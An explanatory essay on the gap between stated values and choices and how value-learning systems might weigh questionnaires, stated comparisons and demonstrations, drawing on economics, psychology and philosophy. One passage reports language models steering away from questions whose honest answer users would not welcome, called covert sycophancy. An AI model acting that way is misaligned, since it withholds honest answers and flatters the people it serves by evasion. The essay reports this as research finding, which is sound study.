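# The gap between stated values and behavior, and how value-learning systems should handle it

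## Three kinds of evidence about a person's values

The value-behavior gap is the difference between the priorities people state and the priorities their choices imply. For example, someone may rank the environment among their top priorities and still drive to work. Economists and psychologists have studied such mismatches for decades, and researchers have recently found similar ones in large language models, which often endorse one ranking of values when asked directly but follow another when a prompt puts them in a particular situation. The gap is a problem for any value-learning system, which is an AI system that estimates people's values from evidence and acts on the estimate. When a person's answers conflict with their habits, the system still has to decide what to do, and supporting one may mean working against the other.

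One of the three main kinds of evidence is the questionnaire, a set of direct questions about how important each value is to a person. One item on a standard questionnaire describes a stranger: "He strongly believes that people should care for nature." Respondents mark how much this person is like them.

A stated comparison is someone's answer when asked which of two values, options or courses of action they prefer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) put such comparisons to 24 language models, using a list of 16 values. In a typical item, the model picks between two values, such as truthfulness and privacy.

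A demonstration is a record of what someone did, such as a log of twenty trips to work, from which an observer infers their aims. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) worked with simulated drivers on a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai, where each demonstration is the list of segments a driver followed. They point out that if an agent always picks option a when b and c are also available, its demonstrations don't show how it ranks b against c. A stated comparison between b and c would provide that ranking directly.

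Clean demonstrations are also scarcer than the literature on behavior suggests, because much of it rests on people's own accounts. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes, and collected 9,416 acts. The short delay left little room for faulty memory, but the researchers still relied on self-reports rather than direct observation.

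### Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaire

Most of this research uses a list of values from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from people's biological needs, the demands of social interaction and the survival needs of groups.

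| Value | Central goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Holding back from acts that upset others or break norms |
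| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees often |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Schwartz reports the same basic structure in samples from 67 countries. Neighboring values are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. In his example, attending church might serve tradition and conformity while working against hedonism and stimulation. Most actions therefore involve a trade-off between values, so knowing how highly someone rates one value is little help in predicting what they will do without also knowing how they rate the values that conflict with it.

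Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure the ten values. Each item describes a person with certain goals in two lines, and respondents choose one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The portraits never name the value under study. The common versions have 40 or 21 items, and the shorter one takes five or six minutes. GESIS, a German social-science institute, publishes scoring instructions for the 21-item version. Under these, each value's score is the average of its items, three for universalism and two for each of the others.

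Researchers then usually center the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's scores, because people use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both score 4 on power, but Ana's ratings average 5 and Ben's average 3. After centering, Ana has −1 on power and Ben has +1, so power ranks low among her values and high among his. Schwartz argues for this correction because trade-offs among values drive behavior, so researchers need to know each value's relative importance.

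Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating can carry information. Someone who rates all ten values low may care less about guiding principles, and centering removes that difference. Centering can also change findings substantially. In a meta-analysis they cite, power correlates with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.57 using centered ratings and −0.25 using raw ones. Schwartz's argument is more relevant to the value-behavior gap, where the question is which value gives way when two conflict.

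Schwartz also addresses the worry that answers to such items are lip service. He lists studies that link the ten values in the expected direction to outcomes such as voting, consumer purchases and choice of university major. These studies compare people with one another. If people who rate universalism higher also buy greener products, their answers are more than lip service, but any one of them may still act against their own stated ranking of values most of the time.

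### From choices to weights

A value ranking orders a person's values from most to least important. Value weights are numbers for how much each value counts in the person's choices. A choice can depend on the weights as well as the ranking, as an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows. A short route through the city center scores −1.8 on efficiency (travel time) and −2.0 on sustainability (fuel use), while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4. The driver therefore takes the highway, even though they rank efficiency first and the city route is more efficient. Weights also depend on units, so if fuel use were measured on a different scale, the same weights of 2 and 1 would describe a driver who trades off time and fuel differently.

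People do not pick the higher-scoring option every time. To allow for that, researchers use a noisy-choice model, a formula in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

Here U(A) is the utility of option A, which is the sum of each value's weight multiplied by how well A does on that value. β (beta) sets how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0, the chooser is equally likely to pick either option. If A is better by one unit of utility, the chooser picks A about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 98% of the time at β = 4. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats β as a measure of how consistent a person's decisions are.

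The formula follows if each option's appeal at a given moment is its utility plus a random amount from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the chooser takes whichever option appeals more. Economists call this the logit model, and AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. It is an assumption that people choose this way. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the formula holds exactly for a language model that has to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), because the model already selects its answer by a rule of this form.

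Now take a commuter who, on a questionnaire, gives sustainability a weight of 0.7 and convenience a weight of 0.3. Over the next 20 working days the commuter drives on 16 and takes the bus on 4. The bus is one unit better on sustainability and the car is one unit better on convenience. If w is the weight on sustainability and 1 − w the weight on convenience, then:

U(bus) − U(car) = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

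With the stated weight of 0.7, this difference is 0.4. At β = 4, the model predicts that the commuter will take the bus on 83% of days, or about 17 out of 20, but the commuter took it on 4.

The same formula can also be used to infer the weight from the trips. The bus share was 0.2, and the formula yields 0.2 when β(2w − 1) equals ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. At β = 4, 2w − 1 is −0.35 and w is about 0.33. This is less than half the weight that the commuter stated, and it reverses the ranking of the values. The calculation is a very small example of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the goals or weights that would explain observed behavior.

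The figure of 0.33 depends on the value assumed for β. At β = 2 the same trips imply a sustainability weight of 0.15, and at β = 10 they imply 0.43. The ranking stays the same, because in this model anyone who mostly drives must put convenience first. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) states the general problem that choice data determine only the product of β and the scale of utility. Someone who chooses consistently but has mild preferences can therefore produce the same data as someone who chooses erratically but has strong ones.

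Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, get around this by fixing β at 1 and reporting only ratios. They had language models diagnose patients and estimated how much more heavily each model weighs a missed illness than a false alarm. They can estimate this ratio because the probability of illness varies from case to case. The commuter faces the same trade-off every morning, so the 20 trips give only one equation for two unknowns, and someone has to assume a β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in simple grid-world simulations that setting β slightly too low was safer than setting it slightly too high. For this commuter, a lower β would push the estimate even further from the stated 0.7.

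The assumption that every departure from the better option is random may matter more. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that a fixed β makes this assumption, even though some departures are systematic biases. If the commuter drives out of habit, the formula has no term for habit, so its effect appears in the estimate as a taste for convenience.

### Scoring the gap

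With only two values a correlation can only come out at +1 or −1, so studies that score the gap use longer lists. Suppose the commuter's questionnaire and trips had covered four values:

| Value | Stated weight | Weight implied by choices |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Convenience | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Low cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two columns of weights rise and fall together, from −1 to +1. Here it is 0, because the large jump in convenience cancels the agreement elsewhere. Spearman rank correlation does the same with ranks instead of weights. The stated ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the implied ones are 2, 3, 1, 4, which gives 0.4. Kemeny distance adds 2 for each pair of values that the two rankings reverse, and 1 for each pair that is tied in only one ranking. Two of the six pairs are reversed here (convenience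 against sustainability, and convenience against safety), so the distance is 4 out of a possible 12. The same mismatch can therefore look like no relationship or moderate agreement, depending on the measure.

Centering affects only comparisons between people. It doesn't change any of these scores, because subtracting the same number from all of a person's ratings keeps their order and spacing the same.

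All three measures are in use. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the 40-item PVQ and then everyday dilemmas whose possible actions each represent one of Schwartz's values. The Pearson correlation between the ten questionnaire scores and the share of choices for each value was 0.41 for 47 people and 0.32 for ten models. Mahajan and colleagues use Spearman correlation over their 16 values and found that it changes a lot with the answer options offered. This is one reason to suspect measurement error in gap scores generally.

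In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied a consultation by the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants divided 100 points among six energy policies and could add a motivation, a reason in words for a particular choice. The researchers derived one ranking of five values from the points and another from the motivations. The average Kemeny distance between the two rankings was 8.0 on a scale from 0 to 20, where two unrelated rankings would average 10.

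That is only a little closer than chance, but part of the distance comes from the method. If a participant gives only one motivation and it mentions one value, the other four values are tied, and those ties can add 6 to the distance even when the rankings don't contradict each other. The researchers had also marked cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so the ranking from points put it first for everyone, whatever they chose.

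### Three meanings of "revealed"

Studies of the gap often contrast "stated" with "revealed" preferences, and the second word covers three different things.

The weakest kind of evidence is a hypothetical choice, made in an imagined situation and never carried out. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses "revealed" for the decisions language models make in concrete, detailed scenarios. A model might first say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then decide whether to switch the track in a scenario where it controls a runaway trolley. Mahajan and colleagues derive their "revealed" rankings from 3,000 written dilemmas. Huang and colleagues built theirs from Reddit posts, including one by a parent whose ex plans to take their three-year-old to a new partner's house. Yamin and colleagues describe their medical decisions as "consequential", but these are also hypothetical choices,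 because the cases are stylized and no patient receives the diagnosis.

In other studies the chooser must carry out the choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models pick one of two tasks and then do it, for example sorting a list alphabetically or sorting one twice as long. They argue that the trolley comparison in *Alignment Revisited* did not test revealed preferences, because the models had no reason to think they faced a real decision. In their own study the choice determines what the model does next, though it is uncertain whether extra sorting burdens a model as it would a person.

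Economists normally mean something stronger, a choice that requires giving something up. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses retirement as its example. Before retirement age, people estimate how likely they would be to retire in various states of health. Later they retire or keep working, and their income depends on that choice. The estimates and the choices can differ because people misjudge or misreport what they would do. They can also differ because people learn things between the survey and the decision, which does not make them inconsistent.

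The term "consequential choice" covers the last two kinds, where the chooser must live with the result or carry it out. The commuter could supply all three kinds. A survey might ask, "It is raining and you are late: bus or car?" A researcher might offer a choice of two free rides and require the commuter to take the one chosen. The 20 trips are the third kind, since they required fares, fuel and time. The formula would give the same implied weight, 0.33, for 16 car choices out of 20, whichever kind of evidence they came from.

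The meaning of a gap depends heavily on the kind of choice that produced it. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's questionnaires and their answers to dilemmas, but both measures record what people say. The result shows that the two ways of asking yield different priorities, but not which, if either, matches what those people do. A gap between a questionnaire and a choice with real consequences is better evidence that conduct departs from stated values. It also has more possible explanations, because money and bus timetables affect real choices but not imagined ones.

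## The view that choices are the better guide

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. People give up nothing by making a statement, so they can shade it to look good or to influence whoever is asking, or make it without much thought. A consequential choice means giving up money, time or some other option, which is a reason to think about what they want. The commuter gave up nothing by putting sustainability first on the questionnaire, but had to pay for every trip to work.

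Choices also force trade-offs that a questionnaire lets people avoid. A respondent can mark every one of Schwartz's portraits "very much like me", and centering those ratings then leaves all ten values tied. But that person can't spend the same $50 on both a charity and a dinner. A value-learning system needs to know how much of one value a person would give up for another, and on this view only choices supply that information.

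### Samuelson's consistency condition

The theory behind this view goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 basing the theory of demand on purchases alone, without assumptions about the buyer's satisfaction. If a shopper buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, the purchase reveals a preference for A over B. For consistency, Samuelson required that the same shopper never buy B when A is affordable, a condition economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

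Suppose bundle A is four cartons of organic milk and two of regular, and bundle B is two of organic and five of regular. Prices change from week to week, and the shopper spends the whole milk budget in weeks 1 and 2.

| Week | Organic | Regular | Cost of A | Cost of B | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $10 | $9 | A |
| 2 | $3 | $1 | $14 | $11 | B |
| 3 | $1 | $1 | $6 | $7 | B |

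In week 1 the shopper chose A even though B was a dollar cheaper. Buying B in week 2 is consistent with that choice, because A cost more than the $11 budget. The week 3 purchase breaks the condition, because the shopper chose B even though A was cheaper. No fixed preference between the two bundles explains both week 1 and week 3, so either the shopper's tastes changed or something other than taste affected a purchase.

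In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to longer chains of choices. A shopper who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C must never reveal one for C over A. Economists can describe a shopper who meets this extended condition as maximizing a utility function. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on their 20 language models. They estimated how often a model's preferences formed a loop, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models produced fewer loops.

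Passing such a test shows only that someone's choices agree with one another. A commuter who drives every day out of habit passes perfectly.

### What people say they would pay

Economists can test whether people would pay what they say they would by asking them to name a price for something and then selling it to them. People tend to state a higher price than they pay with real money, which is called hypothetical bias. This became a practical problem after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a price on cleaning up the Alaskan coast. A clean coast has no market price, so surveys were the obvious way to estimate one.

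List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3. They also found less bias when researchers asked people what they would pay for a good than when they asked what people would accept to give it up. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, rechecked the data and found 16 apparent coding errors. Correcting them left the conclusions much the same, but the difference between the two questions depended on two extreme results from a single study, with ratios of 28.20 and 25.79.

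Murphy and colleagues then assembled their own sample, keeping only studies that used the same method for the stated and the real payment. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) later used larger collections. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) left out public goods such as clean coasts.

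| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average ratio of stated to real payment | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | almost 2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 1.21 | – |

The medians are more informative than the averages because a few very large ratios pull the averages up. In a typical comparison, people who say they would pay $14 actually pay about $10. The samples overlap because Atozou and colleagues included the papers from earlier meta-analyses, so the table's five results are not independent.

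Researchers have several ways to shrink the gap. With "cheap talk", they tell respondents beforehand that people often overstate what they would pay, and ask them not to. With a certainty follow-up, they ask respondents how sure they are of their answers, so that they can adjust the doubtful ones. With consequentiality, they stress that honest answers matter. According to Misti Crane's Ohio State University summary of Penn and Hu's results, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (2018), cheap talk reduces the gap by 41%, certainty follow-ups by 99% and consequentiality by 95%. If someone says $20 but would really pay $10, cheap talk would bring the answer down to about $16 and a certainty follow-up to about $10.

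Atozou and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.08 in results that used such a technique and 1.58 in the rest. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) reports strong evidence that certainty questions can remove the bias completely or even overcorrect it.

These results support the claim that people overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake, but they also show that better questions can reduce the overstatement. If one follow-up question removes nearly all of the gap, a careful survey can sometimes stand in for a sale. The evidence is mixed on whether trade-offs alone make answers more accurate. Schmidt and Bijmolt compared direct questions about price with indirect methods, in which people choose among products that differ in several features, including price. The indirect methods overstated real payments by about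 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, although they resemble shopping and many marketing researchers had expected them to be more accurate. Penn and Hu, who covered a broader range of goods, found that such choice experiments reduced the bias.

All of this research measures error against real payments, which Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume to be unbiased. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary purchase like a carton of milk. For a public good, people may pay less than it is worth to them because they hope others will pay. The stated figure might then be closer to how much they value the good, and "hypothetical bias" would be the wrong name for the difference. Most of the "real" payments also come from experiments, and Wuyang Hu told Crane that he takes those "with a grain of salt as well".

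Some recent experiments find no average difference between real and hypothetical stakes. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that this does not make hypothetical answers safe to use. Suppose shoppers say they would pay $5 for plain coffee, and do pay $5. For coffee with a sustainability label, they say $7 but pay $5.50. A study of plain coffee would find no bias, but the survey would value the label at $2 when shoppers pay only 50 cents for it. Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments and found that the bias in an average answer was often a poor guide to the bias in the effect of a change, and sometimes had the opposite sign. A system estimating value weights also needs to measure the effect of a change, such as how much more someone would give up for a greener option, so accurate average answers don't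 guarantee accurate weights.

### Moral choices made for real

Hypothetical bias concerns prices, but the same gap appears in moral decisions. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that a stranger in another room would receive painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, or the full £1 to stop it. At the end, a random multiplier increased whatever money the participant had left, up to £200. Participants had met the stranger and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched the stranger's hand react on video. The stranger was working with the researchers, and the video was a recording of earlier shocks.

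Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said how much money they would keep. Their average was £1.53, while the people with real money kept an average of £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep any, but everyone in the real group kept some. The researchers also asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

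Real stakes probably account for only part of that difference, because the two groups did different tasks. The readers answered one question about spending the £20 to prevent every shock, while the others made 20 separate decisions and could pay in part. In a second study, the researchers gradually made the imagined version more like the real one, and participants kept more money at each step. In the last version, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds with imaginary money and imaginary shocks. They kept an amount statistically indistinguishable from what the real group kept. These groups are small, but the result counts against the argument from cost, since the last group had nothing to gain or lose. A vague question seems to have caused much of the original gap. So a detailed hypothetical choice may be a fairly good guide to behavior even where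 a general statement of principle is a poor one.

People sometimes behave better than they say they would. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) put 192 students at Ghent University in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told them that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock after 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. 84% of these students pressed the button, while 66% of the 83 students who only read about the situation said they would. If the aim is to reduce total harm, people acted better than they said they would. Someone who thinks it wrong to redirect harm onto a bystander would say they acted worse. Unlike the Cambridge participants, these students had no money to gain from either option.

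The students in the real version had also rated ten written trolley-style dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those ratings did not significantly predict who pressed the button, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". The evidence is less decisive than that conclusion suggests. Each extra point of support for harming one to save many, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one, but the 95% range for the real version runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. The students also varied in how much they believed the setup, and on average they were 55% sure that no shock would come. The results held up when the researchers excluded the skeptics.

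Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already compared imagined and real trolley problems in studies from 2014 and 2015. The closest thing to a replication of the mouse experiment is *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later pair of studies in which 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or direct it to a third. This time, answers to the usual written dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. Bostyn, who worked on the project, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Either description weakens the earlier conclusion that hypothetical answers tell researchers almost nothing about behavior.

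The new studies also revealed a difficulty with inferring values from choices. Each participant faced the decision twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." This person is inconsistent by a simple version of Samuelson's condition, since the options were the same both times, and a noisy-choice model would treat the two choices as indifference or error. But the person was applying a rule about fairness, which an observer could miss without asking about the motivation or tracking who had already suffered.

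### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, programmers specify a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error which behavior earns the highest total. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell instead started from behavior and looked for a reward function that behavior would maximize.

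Economists had long worked on the same problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts economists, who try to recover people's objectives from data, with engineers, who usually take the objective as given and compute what to do. In 1987, for instance, John Rust studied records of when a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced its engines. From these records he estimated the costs that the maintenance superintendent must have been weighing.

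The commuter's 20 trips were separate choices, but inverse reinforcement learning can also handle actions that pay off later. Suppose the commuter gets up half an hour early each day, losing sleep worth 1 unit, and later drives on an empty road worth r units. Suppose also that the commuter multiplies the later benefit by 0.9 because it is not immediate. Getting up early is then at least as good as sleeping in only if:

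−1 + 0.9r ≥ 0

So r must be at least 1.11, and an observer who sees the early starts learns something about how the commuter values an empty road. Ng and Russell's method sets up a condition like this for every situation and every action the person could have taken instead.

Many reward functions satisfy these conditions. Here r could be 1.2 or 50. If the observer doesn't assume a value for sleep, a reward of zero for both sleep and the empty road also fits, because no action is then worse than any other. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This rule gives a usable answer, but the researchers chose it, and it is not evidence about the person.

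Their basic method also assumed that the person acts optimally. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the noisy-choice idea to whole sequences of actions. They used it to learn the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from GPS records, without having to ask the drivers how they traded off distance against turns or road type.

This approach appeals to AI researchers because people find it hard to write down everything they care about. A driver might list speed and safety but forget to mention the space they leave when passing a cyclist, while a demonstration of their driving would show it. Russell's proposal for safe AI in *Human Compatible* (2019) makes human behavior the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

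Choices can also reveal preferences that a questionnaire might miss, as Wang and colleagues found when they let language models choose which questions to answer. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. Based on the researchers' ratings, a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids such a question never has to give a flattering answer.

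### When choices fail to show what people want

The main objection to this view comes from within economics. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears, James Choi and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what someone did, from normative preferences, which reflect the person's actual interests. They list five factors that make the two more likely to differ.

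One is passive choice, where people get an outcome by doing nothing. When employers enroll workers in a retirement plan automatically, many more of them save than when workers have to sign up, even though they are free to decide either way. If similar workers save under one rule and not under the other, at least one pattern reflects the default more than their preferences. The commuter may likewise drive because the car is outside and taking it requires no decision.

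The other four factors could affect the commuter too:

- **Complexity:** the bus fares and transfers may be too confusing to work out before breakfast.
- **Limited experience:** the commuter may never have tried the new express route.
- **Marketing:** years of car advertising may have shaped the habit.
- **Impatience:** at 7 a.m. ten more minutes in bed may win, even if the commuter had planned the night before to catch the bus.

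All five can produce consistent behavior, so Samuelson's condition would not detect them. They also weaken the argument from cost, since people must notice a cost before it makes them think. The same worry applies to online feeds that rank posts by clicks.

Someone who trusts choices can accept every problem on the list and reply that a learner should correct for them or learn from more reliable choices. Beshears and colleagues suggest looking at active decisions, where no default applies, and at the choices people settle on after long experience. Suppose an app made the commuter pick the next day's transport on 6 of the 20 evenings, and the commuter chose the bus 4 times and the car twice. On the other 14 days, the commuter drove without deciding to. With β at 4, the six active choices imply a sustainability weight of about 0.59, compared with 0.33 for all 20 trips. This puts sustainability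 in first place and closes most of the gap from the stated 0.7.

The learner can correct for a bias by including it in the formula. Suppose the extra sleep is worth 1 unit and the later benefits of taking the bus are worth 1.5, but in the morning the commuter counts later benefits at only 60% of their value. The bus then feels worth 0.9, so the commuter stays in bed and drives. A learner that ignores this impatience wrongly concludes that the bus is worth less than 1, while one that accounts for it correctly concludes only that the bus is worth less than 1.67. The learner has to find the 60% figure, perhaps by comparing choices made the evening before with choices made in the morning.

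Both remedies make choices more informative, but they require a judgment about which choices count. A result from AI research shows that behavior alone cannot identify both a person's preferences and their biases. Beshears and colleagues suggest using people's own reports as one source of evidence. In the commuter's case, the six evenings count for more only if the app brought out what the commuter really wants. If the commuter picked the bus to look good on the app, the 14 mornings would be better evidence.

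## The view that considered statements are the better guide

To decide which of a person's choices count, a learner needs a standard other than the choices themselves. One possible standard is the person's considered judgment, or what they say matters to them after thinking it over. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who identified a person's values with the principles and ends they would state "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". Suppose the commuter spends an evening thinking about their priorities, puts sustainability first, and drives to work the next morning. On this view, the system should take the stated priority as its goal and treat the drive as a failure to live up to it.

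The view applies only to statements people have thought about. Someone who ticks a box in five seconds, or says what they would pay for a clean coast without expecting to pay it, has not given the answer much thought. Defenders of the view can therefore accept most of the evidence on hypothetical bias. They still have to explain why reflection should count for more than action, and how a system could recognize a considered statement.

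### Desires people would rather not have

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt gave an influential reason for ranking reflection higher. People have first-order desires to do things, and second-order desires to have, or not to have, certain first-order desires. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

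Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and fights it, while the other never considers whether he wants the desires he has. Each may want both to take the drug and to abstain, but only the unwilling addict sides with one of these desires. Frankfurt argues that by doing so he makes the desire to abstain more truly his own, so he can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will.

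A learner that observes only drug use can't tell the two addicts apart. Suppose each takes the drug on 19 of 20 days. At β = 4, the noisy-choice model estimates that taking the drug has 0.74 more units of utility than abstaining for both addicts, and a system acting on that estimate would help both get more of the drug. It would also treat the unwilling addict's one day of abstinence as a random error, although he says his mistakes were the 19 days he took the drug.

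Someone who trusts choices can reply that the unwilling addict also acts against his addiction. Frankfurt describes him as trying everything he can think of to overcome the craving, and a learner that saw him visit a clinic or throw away his supply would have evidence of the conflict. But it would still have to decide whether those actions or the drug use better showed what he wanted. Frankfurt's answer is to go by the desire the addict himself sides with.

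People can still misreport their desires. Frankfurt allows that someone can be unaware of a desire or deceive themselves about it, and a footnote extends this to second-order desires. A system also shouldn't act on every second-order desire, so it has to identify which desire the person wants to act on. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. A system that supplied the drug because the doctor said "I wish I wanted it" would be making a mistake.

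Online feeds raise the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a viewer who scrolls past one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. The viewer may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it in anger, or not watched at all because their spouse had started talking. In a simplified scoring formula that Brown reproduces, longer expected viewing raises a post's score whatever the reason, so the viewer would probably get similar videos in every case.

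A hurried click is weaker evidence of what a person values than an addict's drug use. The addict at least acts on a strong desire, while Brown argues that a few seconds of viewing barely counts as a decision. Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who offered people screen-time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people evidently want to use their phones less than they do. But setting a limit is also a choice, so the result supports giving more weight to reflective choices as well as reflective statements.

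### Choices made on principle

A choice can mislead us about what benefits a person even when the person fully stands behind it. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticized the assumption that people choose whatever is best for themselves. He calls your motive sympathy if someone else's suffering upsets you, so that helping them also makes you feel better. He calls it commitment if you help because you think the suffering is wrong, even if you expect to be worse off. In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) notes that commitment is the greater threat to the standard theory of rational choice. An economist can count sympathy as part of a person's own welfare, but commitment separates what people choose from what benefits them.

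In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. The first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of politeness but preferred the large one. A learner that inferred his preferences from such polite choices would keep giving him small apples.

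Sen concluded that the "mere observation of actual choices" is not enough to learn what people prefer, and that economists also need "introspection and discussion". This supports the case for statements less directly than Frankfurt's argument does. The polite boy's choice expresses one of his values but doesn't reveal his reason for choosing. Sen's argument therefore gives a value-learning system reason to ask people why they made each choice, but it doesn't show that their answer should override the choice when the two conflict.

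### What it takes to value something

Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing comes closer to a rule that a system could apply. As Jahn and Beck summarize it, valuing something involves at least four elements:

- believing that it is good or worthy
- being prone to certain emotions about it
- regarding those emotions as appropriate
- treating considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do

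Scheffler sums up the last element by calling valuing "deliberatively consequential". *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Alice, who values online privacy. Her friends can expect her to bring up privacy when they discuss careless use of social media. She might still post a photo of her conference talk, because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But if privacy never figured in her thinking, she probably wouldn't value it, whatever she said.

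By the same test, the commuter's stated weight of 0.7 on sustainability is suspect if the commuter never thinks about emissions when choosing between bus and car. If the commuter thinks about emissions most mornings and drives anyway, the value is real but something else outweighs it.

Siebert and colleagues also assume that people will mention the values behind a choice when they explain it. That doesn't follow from Scheffler's account. A person can weigh the cost of a policy carefully and leave it out of a two-line comment because it seems obvious. Mentioning a value also doesn't show how much it matters to the person, which a value ranking requires.

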